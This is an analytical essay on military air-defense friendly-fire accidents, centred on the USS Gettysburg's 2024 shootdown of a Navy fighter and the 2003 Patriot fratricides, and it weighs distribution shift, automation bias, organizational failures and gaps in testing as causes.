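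Eyer relied on unnamed sources, and some of the details are disputed. He says CEC was down altogether, but the investigators complained that IFF was not attaching to CEC tracks, which suggests CEC was working at least some of the time. The Navy has since confirmed that a software fault affected how IFF worked with other systems, which supports the central part of his account.

According to Eyer, Aegis blocks the missile if a friendly reply comes back to the last Mode 5 challenge before firing, so that challenge should have prevented the launch. But the block works only if the reply reaches the software that controls the missile, so an IFF fault that loses the reply also disables the protection against shooting at friendly aircraft.

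### What the crew didn't know about their IFF

The sailors on duty when the ship fired did not know that IFF was failing, according to TWZ. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that the watch was changing as the jets returned, so sailors who had seen the faults may have just gone off duty.

This mattered because the weight of a missing reply depends on how often friendly replies go missing. Let q be the chance that a friendly jet's reply fails to reach the crew. An enemy missile never sends one, so

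odds of a missile after no reply = odds before × 1 / q.

If friendly aircraft fail to reply 1 percent of the time, a missing reply multiplies the odds that a contact is a missile rather than a friend by 100, but if they fail to reply 50 percent of the time, it only doubles those odds. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has published the real one. But a crew who thought their IFF was reliable would have treated the missing replies as strong evidence of an attack, when they were weak evidence that night.

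Even before the challenge, the crew also misjudged how likely an approaching aircraft was to be friendly. Observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and a crew that believes this will take every approaching aircraft for an enemy, even if its equipment works perfectly. The attacking jets had landed, but some of the defending fighters and the jets refueling them were still in the air. The Washington Times (2025) describes the lost jet as one of those returning from the attack on Yemen. The Navy's Atlantic air command said the jet had been on a refueling mission, which fits the timeline better and would explain how the crew overlooked it.

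### An air-defense ship outside the planning

The Gettysburg was the strike group's air and missile defense commander, responsible for protecting all of its ships. It had operated with the group on seven of the 45 days before the accident, and had arrived in the Red Sea on December 18, four days after the Truman. The Navy had planned for the whole group to practice together at sea for ten days before deploying, but a shortage of tanker ships on the East Coast cut this to two. A strike group official told investigators, "We never really got a chance to learn from the integration."

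The Gettysburg's crew had no part in planning the December 21 attack. Members of the Truman's air wing could not remember anyone from the air and missile defense staff being at the briefing. According to Shukla, the crew had a couple of printed slides, which left out the plan for the defending fighters and the distances at which one controller would hand aircraft to another. Many of the crew did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return.

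Commanders changed the plan during the night and kept some of the attacking jets in the air to help defend the ships. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the change surprised him and that he called his superiors about it. An officer on the Truman controlled the defending fighters while the Gettysburg's crew controlled the missiles, so they had to keep telling each other where the friendly aircraft were, which would have been difficult even with working data links.

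Eyer also blames the way the Navy certifies crews. He writes that the Gettysburg completed its training at a standard that would once have failed, and that the Navy deployed it because it had too few cruisers. A senior Navy official said that fleet commanders certify ships for deployment only if they are "manned, trained and equipped", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The investigation supports Eyer more on this point, since it found that the ship's watchstanders were not proficient enough.

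### Five minutes without a cease-fire

The Navy ran the group's air defense through command by negation, in which a subordinate announces an action and carries it out unless a superior objects. The Gettysburg announced over the radio that it was engaging a track "with birds", meaning missiles, and nobody stopped it.

At 23:25 the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, who supervised the fight for the strike group's commander, still gave no order to hold or cease fire. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored, and Eyer says that at least one person on the carrier had said over the air-defense radio circuit that the jet was friendly.

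An order after two or three minutes would still have been too late for both jets, because the second missile left about 40 seconds after the first. The delay was more dangerous for the third aircraft. The investigation nevertheless found that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. He would have had to recognize the mistake from the first announcement or launch, which is a lot to ask in 40 seconds. The investigators also concluded that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the accident. In saying so, the investigators may have been counting the hours in which somebody could have reported the IFF failures.

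### "Neither reasonable nor prudent"

The investigators judged the decision to shoot wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to Hodges, and "neither reasonable nor prudent". But they found that earlier decisions, some of them outside his control, had constrained him, and that his team had been unable to help him regain his grasp of the situation. They thought fatigue might have contributed. The Navy relieved Hodges of command in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he too had failed, by not assessing how much risk had built up in the strike group.

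The phrase "information available" includes more than Hodges is known to have had in mind when he fired. The IFF log was available to his ship, and the friendly symbols were available to the carrier. The finding is well supported as a judgment on the organization. Whether it is fair to Hodges, who had perhaps two minutes to decide, depends on what his team told him, and there is less public evidence about that. The tracks' speed and height are the best evidence against him, because they did not depend on IFF or the data link.

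Official explanations also differ on how much the equipment contributed. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the accident to too little joint training, weak cohesion, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up until somebody responds. It doesn't mention IFF. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, but the same article describes failures of the IFF and the E-2D's radar. Perhaps the Navy was distinguishing broken hardware from faulty software.

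Navy officers were more direct when they briefed reporters. One said the IFF problem "was not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board", and that the Navy had worked with its contractors to fix the software. Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the accident correcting deficiencies in Aegis. That sum also covers other faults, some of which the Navy found while more than 30 of its warships were fighting in the region. The Gettysburg's crew could not have fixed the fleet's software, but they could have reported the fault's effects and stopped relying on IFF replies.

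### The Vincennes and the Gettysburg

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft hit | An Iranian airliner | A U.S. Navy fighter |
| What the crew thought it was | A descending F-14 | An anti-ship cruise missile |
| IFF error | The crew read a military reply that probably came from another aircraft | Friendly replies did not reach the crew or the right track |
| Computer's track | Accurate from takeoff to impact | Labeled "unknown" |
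| Time to decide | 3 minutes 40 seconds after the captain first heard of the aircraft | One to two minutes after detection |
| Distractions | A battle with gunboats | A helicopter landing and a change of watch, after hours of attacks |
| Others who suspected the truth | Operators on USS Sides | People on the Truman |
| Official view of the captain | Not negligent | His decision was wrong |

The two crews made nearly opposite mistakes with their computers. The Vincennes crew disregarded correct data on their consoles, whereas Breaking Defense reports that investigators faulted the Gettysburg's crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This was an unusual form of automation bias. The crew trusted that the system would have shown the jets as friendly if they were, but nobody seems to have relied on a positive claim that they were missiles. Learning from 1988 that crews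 should believe their computers would not have helped in 2024.

The schedules on hand, an airline timetable on the Vincennes and printed slides on the Gettysburg, gave the crews little help. In each case, someone else had known for hours that a harmless aircraft was due. Both times, people elsewhere doubted the identification but failed to get through to the captain. Radars and data links improved in the 36 years between the incidents, but a correct identification still had to reach the captain within a minute or two.

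### Other friendly fire, in the air and at sea

A German warship made a similar mistake in the Red Sea in February 2024. It fired at an American MQ-9 drone, and its missiles missed only because the ship's radar malfunctioned, according to Business Insider.

The United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait on March 2, 2026, during its war with Iran. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the U.S. command for the region, says that "Kuwaiti air defenses" shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six fliers ejected safely. The statement does not specify a weapon, but the shooter was reportedly a Kuwaiti F/A-18, from the same family of fighters as the jet the Gettysburg destroyed. If so, a pilot mistook three allied jets for enemies in daylight, just after 7 a.m.

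On December 4, 2026, an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz after Iran had launched drones and missiles at ships and American forces. The pilot ejected and survived. Two days later, the military gave its first public explanation, "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). It is unclear whether anything hit the F-16 (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The assessment is preliminary, and "incorrect targeting" could mean that a pilot mistook the F-16 for an enemy or that a weapon aimed at something else homed in on it.

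These cases weaken any explanation of the Gettysburg accident that depends only on Aegis, since fighter crews seem to make the same kind of error. They don't show that automation is harmless, because a fighter pilot also identifies distant aircraft largely through radar, IFF and data links. They also don't show whether pilots make such mistakes more or less often than ships do, which would require knowing how many friendly aircraft each had the chance to shoot at.

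## Was distribution shift the cause, or was it human error or poor organization?

Cruiser crews, missile batteries and apparently fighter pilots have all fired at friendly aircraft, and the conditions always differed in some way from those their equipment was designed for. No two engagements are identical, so any accident could be attributed to distribution shift. The term is useful as an explanation only if it is defined narrowly enough to exclude some accidents.

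### A test for blaming distribution shift

An accident can reasonably count as distribution shift if someone recorded the system's design conditions beforehand, the event fell outside them, and the error would have been rarer inside them. Requiring an earlier record keeps investigators from inferring the design conditions from the accident. Comparing error rates rules out differences that had no effect.

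A Patriot failure in the 1991 Gulf War is a clear case of distribution shift, although the system missed a real threat rather than engaging a false one. An Iraqi Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers because the battery's computer had lost precision after running for a long time. According to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, technical specialists already knew about the timing error and had written a patch. They gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for long without restarting it. They made that assumption before the attack, the crew ran the computer for longer than they had assumed, and a recently restarted computer would have tracked the missile more accurately.

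"Rarer" needs a unit. If r is the error rate, then

share of errors due to shift = 1 − r_design / r_use,

so if errors are four times as common in use as under design conditions, shift accounts for three quarters of them. But r can be a rate per engagement or a rate per friendly aircraft, and in 2003 the choice decides the answer. Compared with a war in which missiles were as common as friendly flights, the scarcity of Iraqi missiles accounts for nearly all of Patriot's 18 percent error rate per engagement. It accounts for none of the error rate per friendly flight, which the comparison holds constant. A base-rate shift can therefore show that automatic fire was a bad bargain in Iraq. To explain why a battery hit a particular jet takes an input shift, a concept shift or something else entirely.

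| Case | Kind of shift | What supports or weakens the claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thule radar, 1960 | Out-of-distribution input | The 1957 requirement covered meteors but apparently not the Moon | Strong |
| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Out-of-distribution input | Designers had planned for reflected sunlight, but probably not for this alignment; the explanation is a reconstruction | Moderate |
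| Vincennes, 1988 | Input and base-rate shift | Tools for the open ocean met a crowded gulf, but the altitude data were correct | Moderate for the F-14 label, weak for the reported descent |
| El Paso and Iwo Jima, 1989 | Input shift, if any | A falling drone may have met the gun's ordinary rules | Weak |
| Jarrett and Missouri, 1991 | Input shift, if any | The gun may have malfunctioned or had unsuitable settings | Weak |
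| Yugiri, 1996 | None | The crew aimed at the wrong object in a planned exercise | None |
| Tornado, 2003 | Base-rate and input shift | Missile criteria covered weapons worldwide; Iraq fired few missiles and friendly jets flew constantly | Strong for base rate, moderate for input |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Base-rate and input shift | Crowded radars may have produced false tracks; Central Command gave no explanation | Strong for base rate, moderate for input |
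| Flight 752, 2020 | Input and base-rate shift | The launcher stood near a busy airport, but its misalignment was a fault and its design conditions are not public | Weak |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Concept shift | A missing IFF reply no longer meant much, because of faulty software | Moderate, if faults count |

The two early-warning cases fit well partly because no human decision came between the strange input and the alarm. The Vincennes is harder to rate. Fogarty wrote that its identification tools were designed for the open ocean, but he wrote this after the shootdown. A congressional audit of Aegis testing, which Ding cites, is slightly better evidence. The auditors found the tests too predictable, and they had finished their interviews that March, although the audit appeared three weeks after the shootdown. Too little is public about the American jets lost over Kuwait and near the Strait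 of Hormuz in 2026 to apply the test.

### The case for human error

Other crews with similar equipment in the same theater identified aircraft correctly. The captain of USS Sides judged that the Iranian airliner was no threat. In 2003, a Patriot system labeled a friendly F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, but the battery's officers checked the data and held fire. If distribution shift were the whole explanation, these crews should have failed too. The crews who did fire could usually have found the information that would have stopped them. The Vincennes's consoles showed the airliner's altitude, a Patriot crew could have opened a page showing the target's speed, and the aircraft the Gettysburg fired on were flying too high and too slowly to be most anti-ship missiles.

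These comparisons favor the people who got it right, because the Sides was not in a gunfight and the officers who held fire had more time. Still, they show that distribution shift made mistakes more likely but not inevitable.

Automation bias is the usual name for the crews' errors. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides it into errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's wrong directions, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine did not alert them. The crew that shot down the Tornado committed the first kind. The Gettysburg's crew came closer to the second, because their screens showed no friendly symbol to warn them to stop. The error on the Vincennes fits neither category. The report treats it as a bias against the automation,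 though the officer who passed on the false report of a descent seems to have ignored his console more than distrusted it.

Experiments can measure how readily people defer to a machine. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Participants judged whether airplanes in images belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with 10 or 7 seconds to decide and the plane's features partly or wholly hidden. In most of the real rounds, a supposed teammate then recommended an answer, and the participant could switch to it. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether they described it as extensively tested and trained or as still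 being tested and trained, and whether its advice was correct.

Participants switched in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. That figure apparently includes rounds in which the advice matched their first answer, so the rate when the advice differed was presumably higher. The researchers also scored each person's knowledge of, familiarity with and experience using AI. With other factors held at their averages, the predicted chance of switching after an algorithm's advice was 20 percent for people with the lowest scores, rose to a peak of 25 percent, and fell to 16 percent for people with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion among people who know nothing about AI, over-reliance among those who know a little, and better judgment among those who know a lot.

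Other results make it seem less likely that people are especially prone to defer to machines. People switched most often when the adviser was a well-tested human. Describing an algorithm as well tested raised switching by only 1.7 percentage points, about half as much as making the round harder did.

Switching is also a poor measure of bias. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing, so taking advice was often sensible. A closer measure is the share of switches that improved the answer. Among people who had done badly in practice and were advised by an algorithm, that share rose from about 50 percent for those with the least AI background to nearly 70 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel do this kind of identification and that their judgment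 should not differ much from the public's. But the Army had taught Patriot crews to trust their system, and the participants had no such training. The experiment therefore shows that reliance varies with background, but not how often a trained crew would defer.

Horowitz (2026) suggested that automation bias may become less likely as people learn more about AI. His survey supports this only for people past the middle of the scale of AI background, since those with a little background deferred more than those with almost none.

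### Hawley's causal model

In Hawley's account of the 2003 accidents, automation bias comes at the end of a long chain. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defense center at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's team in 2004 how Patriot units had gotten into a position where such accidents were almost inevitable. The team read documents from the official inquiries, interviewed people and watched crews train. The causal model they drew up runs roughly as follows:

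1. Designers automated what they could and left the operators to "take care of" the rest. Nobody worked out what those leftover tasks were, whether people could do them, how to train for them, or how they affected the reliability of the system and crew together.
2. Tests showed that the software misclassified tracks, but the developers did not fully fix this and the warnings did not reach the training courses. After the 1991 war, the Army believed in the system too strongly to press the matter.
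3. The Army trained crews in routines when they needed judgment, and put inexperienced people in key posts.
4. The crews relied on the computer's labels without question and fired at friendly aircraft.

Hawley warned against blaming the operators too much, because they had done what the Army trained them to do.

The model was never tested statistically, and its conclusion did not surprise Vane, who had asked for the work and had already complained of the crews' "absolute trust in automation". But Hawley had reached a similar view 11 years before the accidents, so it was not hindsight. In 1992 he wrote an unpublished paper on the dangers of automation in air defense, and a senior specialist on the Army's inquiry later told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. That is generous, since Hawley himself says his field can predict the kinds of errors people will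 make but not their number or timing.

The model also includes a distribution shift, though Hawley does not call it one. Over 25 years, upgrades gradually changed the job of Patriot's operators from controlling engagements to supervising a computer. The Army kept training and evaluating them much as it had for the old job, so the crews were working in conditions they had not been prepared for.

### Three theories about organizations

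The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory holds that some accidents are unavoidable. In a tightly coupled system, events follow each other so quickly that a small problem spreads before anyone can stop it. In a complex system, the parts interact in ways that operators can't foresee. Tight coupling calls for central control, but complexity calls for people on the spot who understand the system and can improvise, and no organization can fully have both.

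The F/A-18 shootdown fits this description well. Two batteries reported the same nonexistent or misidentified missile, commanders had put the launchers on standby as a precaution, and an order to get ready apparently caused a launch. Hawley calls Patriot's accidents normal in Perrow's sense. The theory is less convincing for the Tornado shootdown, because testers had already seen Patriot misclassify tracks, which makes it hard to blame the accident on unforeseeable interactions.

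Research on high-reliability organizations examines groups that have few accidents in work where many would be expected, such as nuclear submarines, air traffic control centers and aircraft carrier flight decks. These groups study small failures, defer to whoever knows most, and move authority between the center and the front line as the situation requires. Hawley wrote in 2017 that Patriot units had never met this standard. The Gettysburg belonged to a carrier strike group, yet nobody aboard reported its frequent IFF failures to the group, so a navy's care on the flight deck evidently does not always extend to the air defense around the carrier.

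In the theory, experienced people who work around procedures are also an asset, but their workarounds can backfire. The captain of the destroyer USS John S. McCain used its navigation system in backup mode, partly because he did not understand some of the automatic functions. That mode lacked built-in safeguards, and in 2017 the ship hit an oil tanker and ten sailors died. The 2003 standby order was a similar improvisation by commanders with good reason to distrust the automatic mode.

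Ding objects that both theories look mainly at what happens after equipment enters service. He traces accidents to "waterfall" development, in which a contractor settles the requirements, designs and builds the system, and lets users try it only near the end, when major changes are too expensive. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps that found that 70 to 90 percent of safety-related decisions came at the concept stage.

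Ding's best evidence concerns the Vincennes. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the main contractor for Aegis, had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier systems. In the 1970s he wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, and he remembers screaming at his boss about it. He says the Navy discussed the software requirements with the engineers in a single meeting of a few hours. Jaffe was recalling, decades later, an argument he had lost, but after the shootdown Admiral Crowe asked for nearly the same feature. This suggests that someone who had used such a system in combat could see the need for it. Ding counts more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the official report and none to RCA.

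Ding goes too far when he argues that more experienced Patriot crews probably could not have reduced the risk substantially. The battery that held its fire saw the same faulty label, and its officers reduced the risk by checking it.

Ding's example of success is Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that develops software with constant feedback from users. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, its planning tool began to fail because there were more flights than it was designed to handle. The team made several fixes within 12 hours. This distribution shift did little harm because the people who could change the software were in touch with the people using it. But as Ding acknowledges, this was only one mission, and a scheduling mistake does less harm than a missile fired at the wrong aircraft.

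Others blame one side more firmly. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls brittleness and opacity "upstream design problems, not operator problems", since most of the conditions for oversight are already set by the time a system enters service. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues nearly the opposite, that the real risks of military AI come from how people use it and from overreliance. The 2003 accidents don't fully support either position. Officers who checked the data could catch the computer's mistake, but the Army had not told its crews that the computer made such mistakes.

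### How the Army and Navy used similar machines

Kahn and colleagues compare how the Army used Patriot with how the Navy used Aegis. The two systems can do nearly the same things automatically, so the comparison gives a rough indication of what human control adds.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Automatic engagement was the default in 2002 guidance | Sailors take part in identifying tracks and can do it by hand even in an automatic mode |
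| Crew | Two operators in the battery's shelter | Several qualified officers and enlisted sailors |
| Training | Drills, speed and trust in the system | Warnings that parts of the system may fail |
| Best-known failure | Crews accepted wrong labels | A crew overlooked correct data |

They conclude that an organization can build in a preference for the machine's decision or the human's, and that accidents happen either way. That is well supported, but the comparison can't show which approach is safer because it covers only a handful of accidents, has no error rates, and involves services that faced different threats. Ballistic missiles leave so little time to respond that the Army had better reasons for its automatic default than trust in the machine.

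The Vincennes is also a poor example of people overruling a machine, because the computer made no correct judgment for the crew to reject. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had identified the plane as civilian, but according to the Navy's inquiry, the system had only measured the aircraft's flight correctly, and an operator had labeled it "unknown, assumed enemy".

A 1991 Navy training manual, one of the sources for Kahn and colleagues' comparison, warned sailors that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning and told them to have other aircraft investigate a silent contact. If time was short, however, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The manual therefore told crews to treat a possible fault as a sign of attack, despite its warning about the equipment. It is not known whether the Gettysburg's crew had learned this rule, but they acted much as it prescribes, one month after the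 comparison was published.

The value of human review depends on what happens when the machine is wrong:

P(false engagement) = P(wrong label) × P(a person accepts the label, given that it is wrong).

A reviewer who catches nine out of ten wrong labels cuts false engagements by 90 percent. But a reviewer who sees only the label, or only the evidence used to produce it, will accept most wrong labels. The computer had already used the Tornado's missing IFF reply to label the aircraft, so a second person reading the same screen would have helped little.

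Time and attention also limit review. Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley came to doubt that any training could make people reliable at it. He regards an automated system with a poorly trained crew as fully automatic in practice.

### Objections to calling these cases distribution shift

Distribution shift can affect Patriot and Aegis even though nobody trained them on examples. A test result describes performance only in the kinds of situations tested, however the software was made. An engineer who writes a rule for recognizing missiles makes assumptions about what will be flying, and the rule works badly where those assumptions are wrong. The lack of training data does matter in two ways. Without a data set, nobody can measure how far the conditions of use were from the design conditions. The errors were also easier to foresee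 than those of a learned system. A fixed rule treats the same input the same way everywhere, so someone with access to the code could have worked out before the war that the system might classify a descending jet without a transponder as a missile.

A more serious objection is that any failure can be called shift afterward. The test partly guards against this, since the Yugiri case fails it and several others barely pass. But nobody has published these systems' error rates under design conditions, so the claim that an error would have been rarer under those conditions is always a judgment. That judgment is safest when the mechanism is physical, as in the Moon case. The verdict can also depend on how the design conditions are described. The Tornado's flight was outside Patriot's design conditions if those were "a heavy missile attack", but inside them if they were "an air war with friendly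 aircraft returning to base". The 1987 manual did provide safe-passage corridors for such aircraft. The evidence for input shift in that case is therefore only moderate.

The objection is right about the Tornado's broken transponder, which was a hardware fault. Designers expect some transponders to fail, so one failure among 41,000 flights is well within any sensible design conditions. If those conditions required all the equipment to work, every breakdown would count as a distribution shift.

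The objection is weaker when failures become so common that a signal loses its meaning. On the Gettysburg, a missing reply looked the same on the screen as it always had, but it had become poor evidence of an enemy. This was concept shift even though a software fault caused it, and it explains why the crew's ordinary reasoning led them to the wrong answer. Mode 4's poor performance in 2003 is an intermediate case, because the military knew about the problem and had not fixed it.

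### How the causes combined in the Tornado case

For a jet like the Tornado, the chance of a shootdown on any one flight is

P(no IFF reply) × P(missile label, given no reply) × P(crew fires, given the label).

Nobody knows the true values of the three factors. If they were 1 in 100, 1 in 200 and 1 in 2, the product would be 1 in 40,000, or about one loss in 41,000 flights. The transponder fault belongs to the first factor. Distribution shift mostly affects the second, because Patriot's worldwide missile criteria didn't match the traffic over Kuwait. The third was high because of the crew's training, the rules that let them fire in self-defense, and the missing data link. Halving any one factor would halve the expected losses, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause.

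The factors were connected, however. The missing communications equipment probably deprived the battery of both a second way to check IFF and the information to question the label. Training for a heavy missile attack made the crew quicker to fire in a war where most missile warnings needed further checking.

McCarthy analyzed the accident with a method Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, which treats accidents as failures of control. These failures most often happen when the people or computers controlling a process have an inaccurate model of it. The Tornado's crew thought their transponder was working. According to Hawley, Patriot's users believed the system would not mistake aircraft for missiles. That belief would have done less harm in the war Patriot's designers had prepared for, in which a missile warning was more likely to be real.

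Distribution shift helps explain why such a belief became dangerous in Kuwait, but not why nobody corrected it. Only the Army and its contractor could have narrowed the missile criteria in time, and because they did not, a crew had to make the correction in about a minute.

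## What did testing catch, and what did it miss?

Army tests before the 2003 war had shown that Patriot could mistake one kind of target for another, so the false label on the Tornado should not have been a complete surprise. Sometimes testers found a fault and nobody fixed it. Sometimes the Army relied on a safeguard, usually the crew, without testing whether it worked. And nobody tested certain conditions, such as a sky full of friendly aircraft or a computer that had been running for days.

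The Defense Science Board (2024) explains that developmental tests check whether a system meets its design requirements, while operational tests check whether it does its intended job. The results can differ sharply. PAC-3, an interceptor missile that was new to Patriot in the 2003 war, missed only one of ten targets in developmental tests. When soldiers operated the system in 2002, every operational test had problems, and PAC-3 missiles destroyed two of their five targets, according to the Arms Control Association. DOT&E reported that PAC-3 finished testing without demonstrating that it could be launched in quick succession ("ripple fire"), as Army doctrine calls for against ballistic missiles. Patriot still did well against Iraq's missiles, though most of those engagements used an older interceptor.

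These tests measured whether a missile hit its target. The testing record is worse on whether Patriot had picked the right target.

### Faults that testers found

Hawley reviewed about 20 years of Patriot test reports and assessments to learn why the Army had not acted on the problems behind the 2003 accidents. Some of these problems had begun to appear in earlier tests. Officials had usually dismissed problems with human performance as isolated training issues that could be fixed later, and most were never fixed.

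The Army's procedures made it easy to lose track of a fault found in testing. If the fault is in equipment, the program manager must produce a "get well" plan before the system can be released to units, and an independent evaluator monitors progress. The evaluator can also report faults in training or procedures to the responsible commands, but can't require them to respond. A classification error could be treated as either kind of fault, because a better-trained crew might catch it. If officials treated it as a training problem, no one had to report whether it still occurred.

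Hawley does not say how often Patriot misclassified tracks in the tests, so it is hard to judge how serious the warnings looked at the time. Ignoring a fault that appeared in one run out of ten would have been negligent, but at one in 10,000 it might have seemed reasonable to accept the fault in a system meant to stop a heavy attack.

Mode 4 IFF had also performed poorly in many exercises before it did so in the war. In 2005, the Defense Science Board wrote that it was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix. Part of the reason may be that no single organization was responsible for the fault. A challenge can fail because of the Army's interrogator, another service's transponder, or the codes in either one, and an exercise that records only a missing reply doesn't show which.

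Mode 5, the replacement, was hard to test for a different reason. The Army had to leave it out of ground tests of new Patriot software in late 2008 because the Federal Aviation Administration worried that the interrogators could also transmit Mode S signals, which civil aircraft use. Disabling Mode S transmission resolved the concern, according to the 2009 edition of *Patriot/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, DOT&E's yearly chapter on Patriot.

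It is harder to say whether testing caught the IFF fault aboard the Gettysburg in 2024. A joint test in 2013 found that both Aegis and Patriot fell short in using the last Mode 5 challenge before firing, but no public evidence links that shortfall to the cruiser's software fault. The public evidence about why the fault lasted concerns reporting. The crew did not tell the strike group about its frequent Mode 5 failures, and the problem existed across the fleet. If other crews also treated such failures as a nuisance, the engineers who could have fixed the software may not have known how often it failed.

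### The untested crew

The Army assumed that Patriot's operators would make up for the software's known weakness in classifying tracks. According to Hawley, no test checked this assumption. The Army had some test evidence about wrong labels, but none about how often crews would accept them.

The Army treated soldiers' performance as a matter of "supportability" rather than system performance, so testers concentrated on hardware and software. They relied heavily on questionnaires to learn about the operators, but people who are new to a system can't report problems with functions they don't understand. Testers could have inserted wrong labels into a simulated battle and counted how many the crew accepted.

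The crew's written tasks had also fallen behind the software. In a 2009 trial, the Army reviewed 102 critical tasks for operating Patriot. It confirmed 19 as they stood, made small changes to 19, rewrote 46 and could not test the other 18.

Test results also depend on how well the crew has trained. If poorly trained soldiers fire at a friendly aircraft in a test, nobody can tell whether the software or the training was at fault. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, formerly the General Accounting Office), which audits for Congress, calls this a "hollow test" because it meets the testing requirement but teaches little about the system. Planners sometimes script events that a weak crew can get through, which keeps the test on schedule but removes some of the surprises that would make it useful.

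Crews can also know too much before a test. In 2010, Patriot's operators knew that testers were going to attack their computers, and DOT&E judged the data on their responses to be biased. A test in which soldiers expect a target within minutes is also very different from the long, dull watch that General Vane described. In its report for 2017, DOT&E recommended launching targets unannounced during long periods of waiting and choosing test units with the usual mix of skill.

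### The 2006 test of Patriot's new software

After the 2003 accidents, the Army revised Patriot's software to correct many of the faults that had contributed to them. Soldiers tested the new version, Post-Deployment Build 6, mostly between August and November 2006. DOT&E's chapter for 2006 lists simulated battles at Fort Bliss, Texas, a test of how Patriot worked with other systems, a period of sustained operations, and three flight tests in which Patriot apparently hit every target.

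Hawley's team evaluated the human side of the test and saw fratricides again, presumably in the simulated battles. He writes that fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent" and resembled those of 2003. The conditions included lost tracks, wrongly matched tracks and broken network connections. DOT&E did not mention fratricides in its 2007 chapter. It reported mixed performance against aircraft and cruise missiles, and found that some tasks demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

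The fratricides don't prove that the new software had failed. In the months before the test, Hawley's team had warned that the test unit was completing its training events without reaching the required performance, and planners then rescripted much of the test. The Army also had only one suitable simulator, so it could test only one battery at a time and could not reproduce the way two batteries had reinforced each other's mistake before the F/A-18 shootdown. The simulator did not model IFF either, so the test may have produced more or fewer fratricides than a real battle would, depending on how the testers represented friendly aircraft.

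These doubts were a reason to repeat the test before fielding the software. Instead, Hawley's team came under "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release, on the promise that somebody would fix the problems later. The request for that release contained what Hawley summarizes as the usual "all is well with the system" comments and mostly ignored the problems with crews and training.

Hawley was on the losing side of the dispute he described, but later tests support him. In ground tests, the next version of Patriot sometimes misclassified targets and engaged targets it should have left alone. In 2010 DOT&E found that the system had become too complex for its operators' abilities and training. It reported for 2017 that training was still inadequate for complex engagements, as in the three previous operational tests. The Army's tests that year supported a decision to field another version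 despite what DOT&E called "long-standing shortfalls in reliability and training". That version was also meant to reduce false tracks, which soldiers in Kuwait had seen on their screens about 15 years earlier.

### Skies with too few friendly aircraft

In 2005 DOT&E recommended testing Patriot during joint exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, sensors and weapons. That recommendation was still open 12 years later, as was one for a flight test against a target that behaved like an anti-radiation missile, the kind of weapon the computer had mistaken the Tornado for. The Army obtained a suitable target through the Navy but lost it to a higher-priority project.

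Even if the Army had flown that test, the results would mainly have shown whether Patriot could recognize and stop a real anti-radiation missile. To learn how often Patriot mistakes a jet for one, testers need many jets descending toward a battery, some with their transponders off. A test with few friendly aircraft can hardly measure false positives, even if it has enough missiles to measure false negatives well.

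Early Aegis testing and training had a similar weakness. Congressional auditors had found the operational tests too predictable, and the exercises that Fogarty listed for the Vincennes all involved threats. If everything that approaches in an exercise is hostile, a crew can get a perfect score by firing at everything. Fogarty recommended adding imitation airliners, which suggests that crews had not had enough practice in deciding not to fire.

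### A clock that ran too long

The Patriot battery that failed to stop the Scud at Dhahran on February 25, 1991, had been running continuously for a long time, another condition that testing had not covered. The failure was a missed threat, not a misidentification. The fullest public account is GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

The designers had expected Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. They expected each battery to move often to avoid detection and to operate for only a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia the batteries generally stayed in one place, and their targets flew at about 3,750 miles per hour. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

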